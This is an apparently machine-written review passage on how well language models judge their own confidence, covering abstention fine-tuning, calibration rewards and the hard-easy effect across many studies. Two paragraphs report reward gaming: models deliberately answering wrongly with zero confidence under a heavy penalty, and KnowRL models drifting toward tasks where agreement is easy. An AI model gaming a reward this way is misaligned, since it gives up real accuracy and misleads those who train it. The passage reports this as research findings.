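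1. The model answers 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The researchers train a linear probe on its hidden states to separate the questions it got right from those it got wrong.
2. They compute the probe's score, w·x + b, for each of the roughly 77,600 remaining training questions. Here x is the hidden state, and w and b are the probe's learned weights and offset. The score is zero on a dividing plane, and a question's distance from the plane is |w·x + b|/‖w‖.
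3. They keep the 25% of questions farthest from the plane, about 19,400.
4. They train the model to give the correct answer to questions on the "known" side and to say "I don't know" to those on the other side.

The last step means GeoDe's labels come from the probe rather than from the model's answers, so the filter is not the only difference between GeoDe and R-Tuning.

The reliability score in the table is the harmonic mean of two F1 scores, multiplied by 100. One rewards answering the questions that the original model got right, and the other rewards declining those it got wrong. The training did not include Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The GeoDe rows use the hidden state from just before the model answers.

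| Training of Qwen3-8B | Source of labels | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, only a prompt to admit ignorance | — | 63.2 | 59.8 |
| R-Tuning, no filter | answers | 75.0 | 58.7 |
| R-Tuning, only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers | answers | 76.2 | 60.0 |
| Probe labels, no filter | probe | 73.3 | 59.4 |
| GeoDe, farthest 25% | probe | 77.6 | 61.6 |
| GeoDe, middle 25% | probe | 74.6 | 58.4 |
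| GeoDe, nearest 25% | probe | 73.2 | 58.0 |

Training on the farthest questions worked best, but the differences were small. On TriviaQA, training on even the nearest questions gave a score 10 points above prompting alone, and training on the farthest added only 4.4 more. On Natural Questions, several of the trained models did worse than prompting alone.

Comparing the two R-Tuning rows tests the middle-band hypothesis more directly, because that filter uses the model's answers. It keeps a question with probability p¹⁰ + (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 0.2% at p = 0.5, 35% at p = 0.9 and 90% at p = 0.99. The filter therefore removes nearly all intermediate questions, along with many that the model usually gets right. Reliability rose by 1.2 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. The TriviaQA gain came entirely from better abstention. The F1 score for abstaining rose from 74.3 to 77.0, while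 the F1 score for answering fell from 75.8 to 75.5.

A gain of about one point is hard to interpret because the scores are averages over three runs, without a measure of how much the runs varied. Filtering can also change the proportion of known questions in the training set. In a separate experiment with 20,000 training questions, An and colleagues found that raising this proportion increased both right and wrong answers. Some of the gain could therefore come from a better mix of known and unknown questions instead of cleaner labels.

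GeoDe's larger gain has a similar problem. Its score peaked when the researchers kept 25% of the questions and was lower at 50% (75.6) and 12.5% (73.4). They attribute the lower score at 12.5% to a shortage of data. If they chose 25% because it did best on these tests, the reported lead is somewhat too high. The advantage over R-Tuning also varied by model and test. It was 2.7 points for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, but Qwen3-1.7B did slightly worse with GeoDe than with R-Tuning on Natural Questions (53.8 against 54.1).

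Even a large gain wouldn't show at which values of p the remaining errors occur. The reliability score sorts test questions into known and unknown by the original model's answer, so it can't distinguish questions with p = 0.6 from those with p = 1. One of GeoDe's biggest improvements was on questions about invented entities, for which p is always 0. Qwen3-8B abstained on 94.5% of these questions with GeoDe and 78.2% with R-Tuning.

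### What the probe finds near its plane

An and colleagues also sorted questions into ten equal groups by distance from the plane. In the nearest group, the probe's AUROC for separating known from unknown questions was below 0.6. They take this to confirm that closeness to the plane is a major source of noise.

Much of this result follows from grouping the questions by their distance from the probe's plane. The probe turns its score into a probability, which is 0.5 on the plane and approaches 0 or 1 far from it. Distance therefore measures the probe's confidence, and the nearest group contains the questions with probabilities closest to 0.5. Suppose a perfectly calibrated probe gives the questions in this group probabilities spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6. Its AUROC within the group will be only 0.57. If the farthest group has equal numbers of questions at 0.05 and 0.95, the AUROC there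 will be 0.95.

A probe output of 0.5 also doesn't mean that p is 0.5. The questions near the plane could be a mix of ones the model always gets right and ones it never gets right, which the probe can't separate. None of them would then be intermediate, and their labels would be perfectly reliable.

A question's position can also shift with its context. In one example, the probe estimated a 0.61 chance that Qwen3-8B knew where Latin originated. The estimate fell to 0.46 when the researchers added a passage containing the expected answer. It rose to 0.72 when they added a passage without the answer, and the model then answered incorrectly.

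### Keeping the uncertain questions

Researchers can keep uncertain questions in training but give them a different target. In *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) sampled several answers per question and sorted the questions into known, uncertain and unknown. For uncertain questions, they trained the model toward the correct answer and away from its own wrong answers. For unknown questions, they trained it toward "I don't know".

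The truthful rate is the share of questions that the model either answered correctly or rightly declined. Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, had a truthful rate of 78.2% on TriviaQA when trained with the full three-part loss, compared with 73.2% after ordinary abstention fine-tuning. Removing the part of the loss that handles uncertain questions lowered the rate to 74.4%. Removing either of the other two parts lowered it less.

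The improvement from including such questions, which looks like evidence against leaving them out, may not be in self-evaluation. Adding the loss for uncertain questions raised the share answered correctly from 26.5% to 37.3% but lowered the share rightly declined from 47.9% to 40.9%. Training on correct answers could have just strengthened facts the model had only partly learned. The three-way split also improved Mistral 7B much less over ordinary abstention fine-tuning, from 72.2% to 73.5%.

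The best lower cut-off for "uncertain" was 0.7, so a question with p = 0.5 counted as unknown. The truthful rate was 77.2% with a cut-off of 0.5 and 73.6% with a cut-off of 0.9. These results support keeping questions that the model usually gets right, but provide less evidence about those near p = 0.5.

Using several answers to set the labels can help even without a third group. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of R-Tuning that took ten answers per question and marked the half of the questions with the most varied answers as "unsure". This version was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones than the version with labels based on one answer in all six comparisons on a set of factual questions, but in only two of six on multiple-choice questions. Like other measures of agreement, this method can't detect a mistake that the model keeps repeating.

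### Rewarding calibrated estimates

Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, can avoid labels of known and unknown altogether. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had Qwen2.5-7B reason, answer and then state a confidence c. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of c. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

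p − (c − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (c − p)².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence c equals its probability p of answering correctly. It also rises with p, so the model gains by being both accurate and honest about its confidence. At p = 0.5, the average reward is 0.25 for a stated confidence of 0.5 and zero for a stated confidence of 0 or 1. Individual outcomes are unpredictable at this difficulty, but the average reward still favors the right estimate, so intermediate questions are useful training data.

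*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* reaches the same formula from abstention.

This 2025 paper takes a reward for answering or declining at a given risk threshold and averages it over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A model trained this way outputs one number, to which users can apply a threshold based on how serious an error would be. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also using the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

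Damani and colleagues trained on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and they removed some of those paragraphs. Their reward lowered the expected calibration error to 0.03, from 0.37 with a reward for correctness alone, and accuracy hardly changed (62.1%, from 63.0%). On mathematics, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

Much of this improvement could come from lowering confidence on all questions. On the paragraph questions, the Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that was right 62.1% of the time and always stated 62.1% confidence would score 0.235. The AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.69, so the model also learned to tell some right answers from wrong ones.

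Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) broke down such results by difficulty in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems, which they grouped into thirds by how often another model, Llama 3.1 8B, had solved them. The trained models got about 95% of the easy problems right, 75% of the medium ones and 32% of the hard ones. The table shows average confidence minus accuracy.

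| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | +0.04 | +0.24 | +0.66 |
| Correctness minus squared error | −0.09 | −0.03 | +0.19 |
| Heavier penalty for overconfidence | −0.12 | −0.11 | +0.11 |

The squared-error reward reduced bias most on the hard problems, where it had been largest, and nearly eliminated it on the medium ones. A hard-easy effect remained. The heavier penalty lowered confidence in all three groups, which helped on hard problems but made the model more underconfident on the others.

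"Medium" here is based on another model's success rate, not Qwen's own success rate p. The errors could also vary widely even if the bias is near zero. Tan and colleagues sampled 16 answers per problem, so their data could show the errors at each level of p directly.

Too large a penalty can also favor wrong answers. If the squared error counts double, a model that reports its true probability of being correct, p, has an expected reward of 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. At p = 0.4 it is −0.08, so the model does better by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence, which gives a reward of 0. Tan and colleagues saw signs of this on questions with missing paragraphs. Accuracy was lower than with a correctness-only reward, falling from 63% to 53% on easy questions, from 43% to 23% on medium ones and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. It fell to almost zero on one set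 of mathematics problems but barely changed on another.

Rewarding consistency can also drive intermediate questions out of training. In *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025), two small models invented tasks and judged eight times whether each was feasible. The reward was the share of verdicts that agreed with the majority, so eight identical verdicts earned full reward even if they were all wrong. An even split earned only half, although it may better describe a task the model can do half the time. During training, the models drifted toward very simple or very complex tasks, on which agreement was easy, and the researchers had to add filters to limit this. Both models still improved at recognizing unanswerable questions on SelfAware, with F1 scores rising from 56% to 63% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 62% to 68% for Qwen2.5-7B.

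## Is overconfidence spread over all levels of difficulty?

After Tan and colleagues trained a small model with a squared-error reward, it was still overconfident on hard mathematics problems and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues found the same hard-easy effect in widely used models that had no such training. This is a problem for the general-overconfidence hypothesis, because lowering every confidence estimate would reduce the overconfidence on hard questions but worsen the underconfidence on easy ones.

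The researchers preregistered the study, committing to a set of analyses in advance. They tested five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, and six chat models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. On most tests, each model reasoned briefly, answered, and stated the probability that its answer was right.

Overall, the models' confidence averages 88% and their accuracy 79%, but the gap varies widely between tests. The table shows results averaged over all eleven models for five of the six tests. In HaluEval, the models judge answers supplied to them, so "accuracy" there is the share of supplied answers that were correct.

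| Test | Accuracy | Confidence | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SciQ (science questions) | 96% | 91% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 94% | 82% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 82% | 92% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 59% | 84% | +25 points |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 52% | 69% | +17 points |

Except for Llama 3.1 8B, which was overconfident throughout, the models were underconfident on the two easiest tests, SciQ and SAT-EN, and overconfident on the rest. Researchers who used only those two tests would have concluded that models are underconfident, so any average over several tests depends partly on which tests the researchers chose.

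The logic puzzles allow a cleaner comparison, because the same 86 questions were easy for some models and hard for others. DeepSeek-R1, o3 and two Gemini 2.5 models got about 96% of them right, with an average confidence of 94%. The other seven models got 37% right, with an average confidence of 78%. The two groups differed by 59 points in accuracy but only 16 in confidence.

These results compare whole tests, and every model except o3 ran at temperature 0, so the results don't show how confidence varies with p, a model's accuracy on a single question.

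### Guessing an age at death

The sixth test is LifeEval, the task described earlier in which models guess a person's age at death and the true probabilities are known. Changing the person's sex, the minimum age and the allowed range produced 808 questions of widely varying difficulty.

| Allowed range | Average confidence | True probability | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | +24.6 points |
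| 5 and 10 years, combined | about 64% | about 56% | about +8 points |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | −11.5 points |

Michael and colleagues show the 5-year and 10-year results only in a chart. The middle row comes from the overall averages, on the assumption that each range had the same number of questions.

A straight line through the first and last rows is roughly c = 0.29 + 0.56p, close to the compressed model described earlier. It crosses c = p at about 0.66. If the estimates were only compressed toward the middle of the scale, the crossing would be near 0.5, so there is also some overconfidence.

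Nearly all of that extra overconfidence came from the chat models. Their average confidence was 66.5%, while their average chance of being right was 52.8%. For the reasoning models, the two figures were 53.5% and 54.2%, so they were not overconfident on average on this task.

Reasoning models also adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than chat models did. The researchers defined a question's difficulty as one minus the best possible guess's chance of success, and measured how fast overconfidence rose with it. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as fast as the chance of success does, and a slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The average slope was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. When the best possible chance of success fell by 10 points, confidence fell by about 8 points in reasoning models and about 3 in chat models.

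The slope varied a lot between individual models. Claude Haiku 3's was 0.996, so its confidence hardly depended on whether it had to guess within one year or twenty, while DeepSeek-R1's was 0.053. Chat and reasoning models overlapped, since the chat model Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.192) adjusted its confidence to difficulty better than the reasoning model Claude Sonnet 4 (0.327).

Some models may have memorized the official US life tables, which supply the true probabilities. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the models' written reasoning for signs of this. It found strong evidence in 22% of all responses, including more than 70% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding all responses with such evidence barely changed the average slopes, which were then 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models. Three of the reasoning models had only 35 to 45 responses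 left, so their new slopes are imprecise. But Claude Sonnet 3.7, which showed almost no sign of having memorized the tables, had a slope of only 0.18.

LifeEval is difficult because the age at which a person dies depends partly on chance. People die at many different ages, so a model that guessed 78 every time would still have only a small chance of being within a year. In the question about the Lloyd Webber musical, by contrast, the fact is fixed and the model's answers vary. A good result on LifeEval is therefore little evidence of self-knowledge.

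A bad result on LifeEval is more informative because the prompt states the allowed range, whereas a model may have no way of telling that a trivia question is hard for it. Chat models mostly failed to use this information. They gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, but rounding to the nearest 5% moves an estimate by at most 2.5 points, which is too little to explain the failure.

### Harder exams and longer tasks

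Confidence also responds too little to difficulty on ordinary exam questions. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested three models from 2024 on high-school, college and expert questions in physics, chemistry and biology. When GPT-4o gave its confidence along with its answer, it got 95% of the high-school biology questions right, with a calibration error of 3 points. On expert chemistry it got 35% right, with an error of 49 points. If nearly all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence on expert chemistry was still about 84%, only about 10 points lower than on high-school biology, although its accuracy was 60 points lower.

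GPT-4o's error was more closely related to its accuracy than to the level of the exam. It got 96% right on college biology with an error of 4 points, but 72% right on high-school physics with an error of 21 points.

Xu and colleagues also asked the models to estimate how many of ten questions they could answer, without answering them. This cut GPT-4o's error on expert chemistry from 49 points to 16. But for Llama 3 70B on college biology, where its accuracy was 90%, the error rose from 1 point to 17. Both changes would be consistent with a general lowering of confidence. Xu and colleagues conclude that models respond less to difficulty than people do, but the human data came from an older study with different questions, so the comparison is rough.

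Newer models also judge difficulty poorly on graduate economics problems. Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, gave 38 models 60 microeconomics problems and separately asked them to rate each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The correlation between rated difficulty and accuracy was only −0.185, where −1 would be a perfect match. The table divides the model-problem pairs into four groups by rated difficulty.

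| Model's own difficulty rating | Accuracy | Never right in ten attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 to 4.0 | 67% | 14% |
| 4.2 to 6.5 | 68% | 13% |
| 6.6 to 7.5 | 59% | 20% |
| 7.6 to 9.5 | 38% | 42% |

The models could pick out the hardest problems, but their accuracy was about the same on problems they rated 2 as on those they rated 6. When a model gave a problem one of the lowest ratings, it then failed all ten attempts 14% of the time.

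Akimitsu also added an irrelevant passage to each problem. This lowered accuracy by 12 points, yet the models rated the altered problems about 0.2 points easier, a difference that could be due to chance. A difficulty rating isn't quite a self-estimate, because a model could rate a problem as hard and still give itself a high chance of solving it. The figures also combine 38 models that may use the scale differently, which would weaken the correlation.

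Recent models can still be overconfident on average. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (October 2026), Choi, Kuai and colleagues reported that all eight models they evaluated were overconfident on 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, a test that combines text with images. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 10.1 points for Claude Sonnet 5, the smallest gap, and by 59.6 points for the worst model.

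Claude's expected calibration error was 10.8 points, almost the same as its average gap. Underestimates would have lowered the average gap but not the calibration error, so Claude must have been overconfident, or nearly accurate, at almost every level of stated confidence.

General overconfidence could explain this, and so could the hard-question hypothesis, because MMMU-Pro is a hard test on which the models got between 27% and 64% right. Choi and colleagues took one answer per question and didn't group the questions by difficulty, so their results don't distinguish between the two hypotheses.

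Forecasts of success on longer programming tasks have the same limitation. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks and asked each model to judge its own finished work. Gemini 3 Pro predicted success 77% of the time on average and succeeded 22% of the time. The figures were 73% and 35% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Across all the ways of asking for an estimate, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

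A model's confidence can fall during a task. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success had fallen to 17%, below its actual success rate. But its confidence fell about as much on tasks it went on to solve as on those it failed. Barkan and colleagues found that older Claude Sonnet models instead became more overconfident as they worked through a different set of programming tasks.

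### Questions that a model always gets wrong

If a model's confidence doesn't vary with difficulty, its overconfidence must be largest on questions it never gets right. A model that always estimates its chance of answering correctly at 0.8 is too high by 0.8 when the true probability p is 0, too high by 0.3 when p = 0.5, and too low by 0.2 when p = 1.

The gap at p = 0 can be even larger if a model bases its confidence on how consistent its answers are. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model's self-estimate is the share of its samples that agree with its most common answer. That share is p when the right answer is more common and 1 − p when the wrong one is.

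| p | Bias if the estimate is always 0.8 | Bias if the estimate is based on agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.80 | +1.00 |
| 0.25 | +0.55 | +0.50 |
| 0.5 | +0.30 | 0 |
| 0.75 | +0.05 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0 |

The agreement-based estimate is perfect when p is 0.5 or higher. It is wrong only on questions the model usually gets wrong, and its error is largest when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Yax and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models trained to predict their own accuracy.

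People show this pattern too. Koriat (2018) analyzed 16 experiments with two-option questions and found a U-shaped relation between confidence and the share of people who got each question right. Among questions that most people got right, confidence rose with that share. Among questions that most people got wrong, confidence rose as the share fell.

Koriat argues that many studies find a positive relationship between confidence and accuracy only because people tend to answer most of the questions correctly. Similarly, a language model's confidence could look more trustworthy than it is if a test has few questions that reliably mislead the model.

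It is hard to measure how often models repeat the same wrong answer. Fang and Tang sorted questions using seven answers to each. They found that the share of "confident unknown" questions, where the model consistently gave the same wrong answer, remained high even when the prompt included the relevant fact. Adding the fact mainly reduced the categories where the model's answers varied. However, they graded answers by exact match, so a question would also count as "confident unknown" if the model consistently gave a correct answer worded differently from the reference answer. The models they tested are also old now.

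Akimitsu's experiment offers a little more evidence. Adding the irrelevant passage lowered the accuracy of models with no reasoning mode by 14 points, but their answers varied slightly less between attempts. At least some of these models must have repeated the same wrong answer. Models that reason by default also lost accuracy, and their answers became slightly less consistent.

A model that never gets a question right could still avoid overconfidence by expressing doubt. Aijaz and colleagues measured how often five models expressed doubt about obscure facts they failed to recall. They prompted the models only for a concise answer, and counted a fact as hedged if at least one of a model's eight answers contained a phrase such as "I don't know".

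| Model | Unknown facts hedged, Arabic | Unknown facts hedged, English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 70.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 5.5% | 0.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.7% | 0.1% |

For more than 90% of these facts, none of the eight answers was right, so p was close to 0 in both languages. If hedging depended mainly on p, Llama would hedge at similar rates in both, but its Arabic rate was ten times its English rate. Some of the difference could come from the counting method, which searched for 13 phrases in the two languages and may have caught more of the hedges in Arabic. Even so, all five models hedged more in Arabic.

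The hedging rates for single answers are lower, because one hedged answer out of eight was enough for a fact to count as hedged. Over all the Arabic facts, known and unknown, Gemma-4-12B hedged in about 1% of its answers, was right in 8.5% and was wrong without hedging in 90%.

Gemma seems to have some signal that a fact is unknown to it. When Aijaz and colleagues let it reason before answering, it produced an average of 1,062 reasoning tokens for unknown Arabic facts and 561 for known ones. But with reasoning, it hedged even less often, in 0.3% of its answers. GPT-OSS-120B also reasoned about twice as long on unknown facts, while Qwen3.6 reasoned about equally long on both.

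These rates can't be compared directly with stated confidence, because an answer without a hedge isn't equivalent to a stated confidence of 100%. They do show how many cases there can be among hard questions, where even moderate overconfidence on each question adds up.

### Is the hard-easy effect a statistical artifact?

Psychologists have argued about the hard-easy effect for decades. As Juslin and colleagues recount, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff drew attention to it in 1977. In a typical experiment, people choose which of two countries, such as Finland and Zambia, has the larger population and state their confidence from 50% to 100%. They are overconfident on question sets where they get fewer than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets. Early explanations cited biases in thinking, such as recalling mainly evidence that supports one's chosen answer.

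One objection was that experimenters choose too many tricky questions. If people judge by clues that usually work, a test full of questions where those clues fail will make them look overconfident. Several studies found that overconfidence shrank or disappeared when researchers picked questions at random from a subject. Critics replied that the random sets were simply easier, and produced new studies in which people were overconfident on hard questions. So the hard-easy effect became a main argument for a real bias.

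Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) raised a different objection in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, that random error can produce both results from the same data, depending on how the judgments are grouped. Studies that grouped judgments by true probability generally found underconfidence, while studies that grouped them by stated confidence often found overconfidence.

Suppose a person answers four equally common kinds of question, with chances of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 of being right. She knows these chances exactly, but each report she gives is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, capped at 1. When she reports 1.0, the true chance is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.0, so she is right 95% of the time and looks overconfident. On the questions she always gets right, she reports 0.9 or 1.0 equally often, an average of 0.95, and looks underconfident.

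Calibration plots in studies of language models group answers by stated confidence, while the hypotheses compared here group questions by p. A model can be overconfident when it reports 100% confidence and still be underconfident on the questions it always gets right.

Juslin and colleagues added that the change from overconfidence to underconfidence occurs near 75%, as expected from random errors, because 75% is the middle of a scale from 50% to 100%. The effect in their data nearly disappeared once they corrected for such errors. Merkle concluded that people of all types will show the effect in almost all cases. Finding it in a language model is therefore unsurprising and doesn't by itself indicate a flaw in the model's self-evaluation.

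Part of the effect may still recur with new questions. In *The trouble with overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy report that people overestimate their scores on hard tests but believe they did worse than others, and that both errors reverse on easy tests. Their explanation is that people aren't sure how well they did, so their estimates stay close to what they expected beforehand. People know even less about how others did, so their estimates for others stay even closer to their expectations.

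Lévy-Garboua, Askari and Gazel (2017), in *Confidence Biases and Learning among Intuitive Bayesians*, asked 410 people to predict their chances of passing three increasingly hard levels of anagrams. People were underconfident about the first level, which 87% of them passed, and became overconfident as the levels got harder. Sorting questions by lucky or unlucky results can't explain this effect, because the researchers chose the levels before anyone played.

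The statistical objections also fail to explain several results on language models. In LifeEval, luck does not affect measured accuracy, and the bottom of the scale has only a small effect. If a model's estimates equalled the true probability of 9.6% plus normally distributed noise (standard deviation 0.15), it would be overconfident by about 2 points on average, far less than the 25 points observed.

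The overconfidence in the exam results is too large to be due to luck. With 86 logic puzzles, chance typically moves a model's accuracy by about 5 points, while the seven weaker models were overconfident by an average of 41 points. Xu and colleagues used exam levels that were set in advance, as in the anagram experiment. Sampling noise can't explain the results of Yax and colleagues either. When Aijaz and colleagues retested one model, nearly all the facts they had labeled unknown kept that label.

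The studies of average overconfidence don't sort questions by accuracy, so that artifact can't affect them. They are still open to the older objection about the choice of questions. Benchmark developers look for questions that current models get wrong, because a test that every model passes is of little use. Overconfidence on such a test may not carry over to the questions people normally ask.

As shown earlier, even a perfectly calibrated model can show a real hard-easy effect if it can't tell how hard each question is. That doesn't explain the effect on LifeEval, where the prompt indicates difficulty by stating the allowed range. DeepSeek-R1's low slope shows that a model can use this information.
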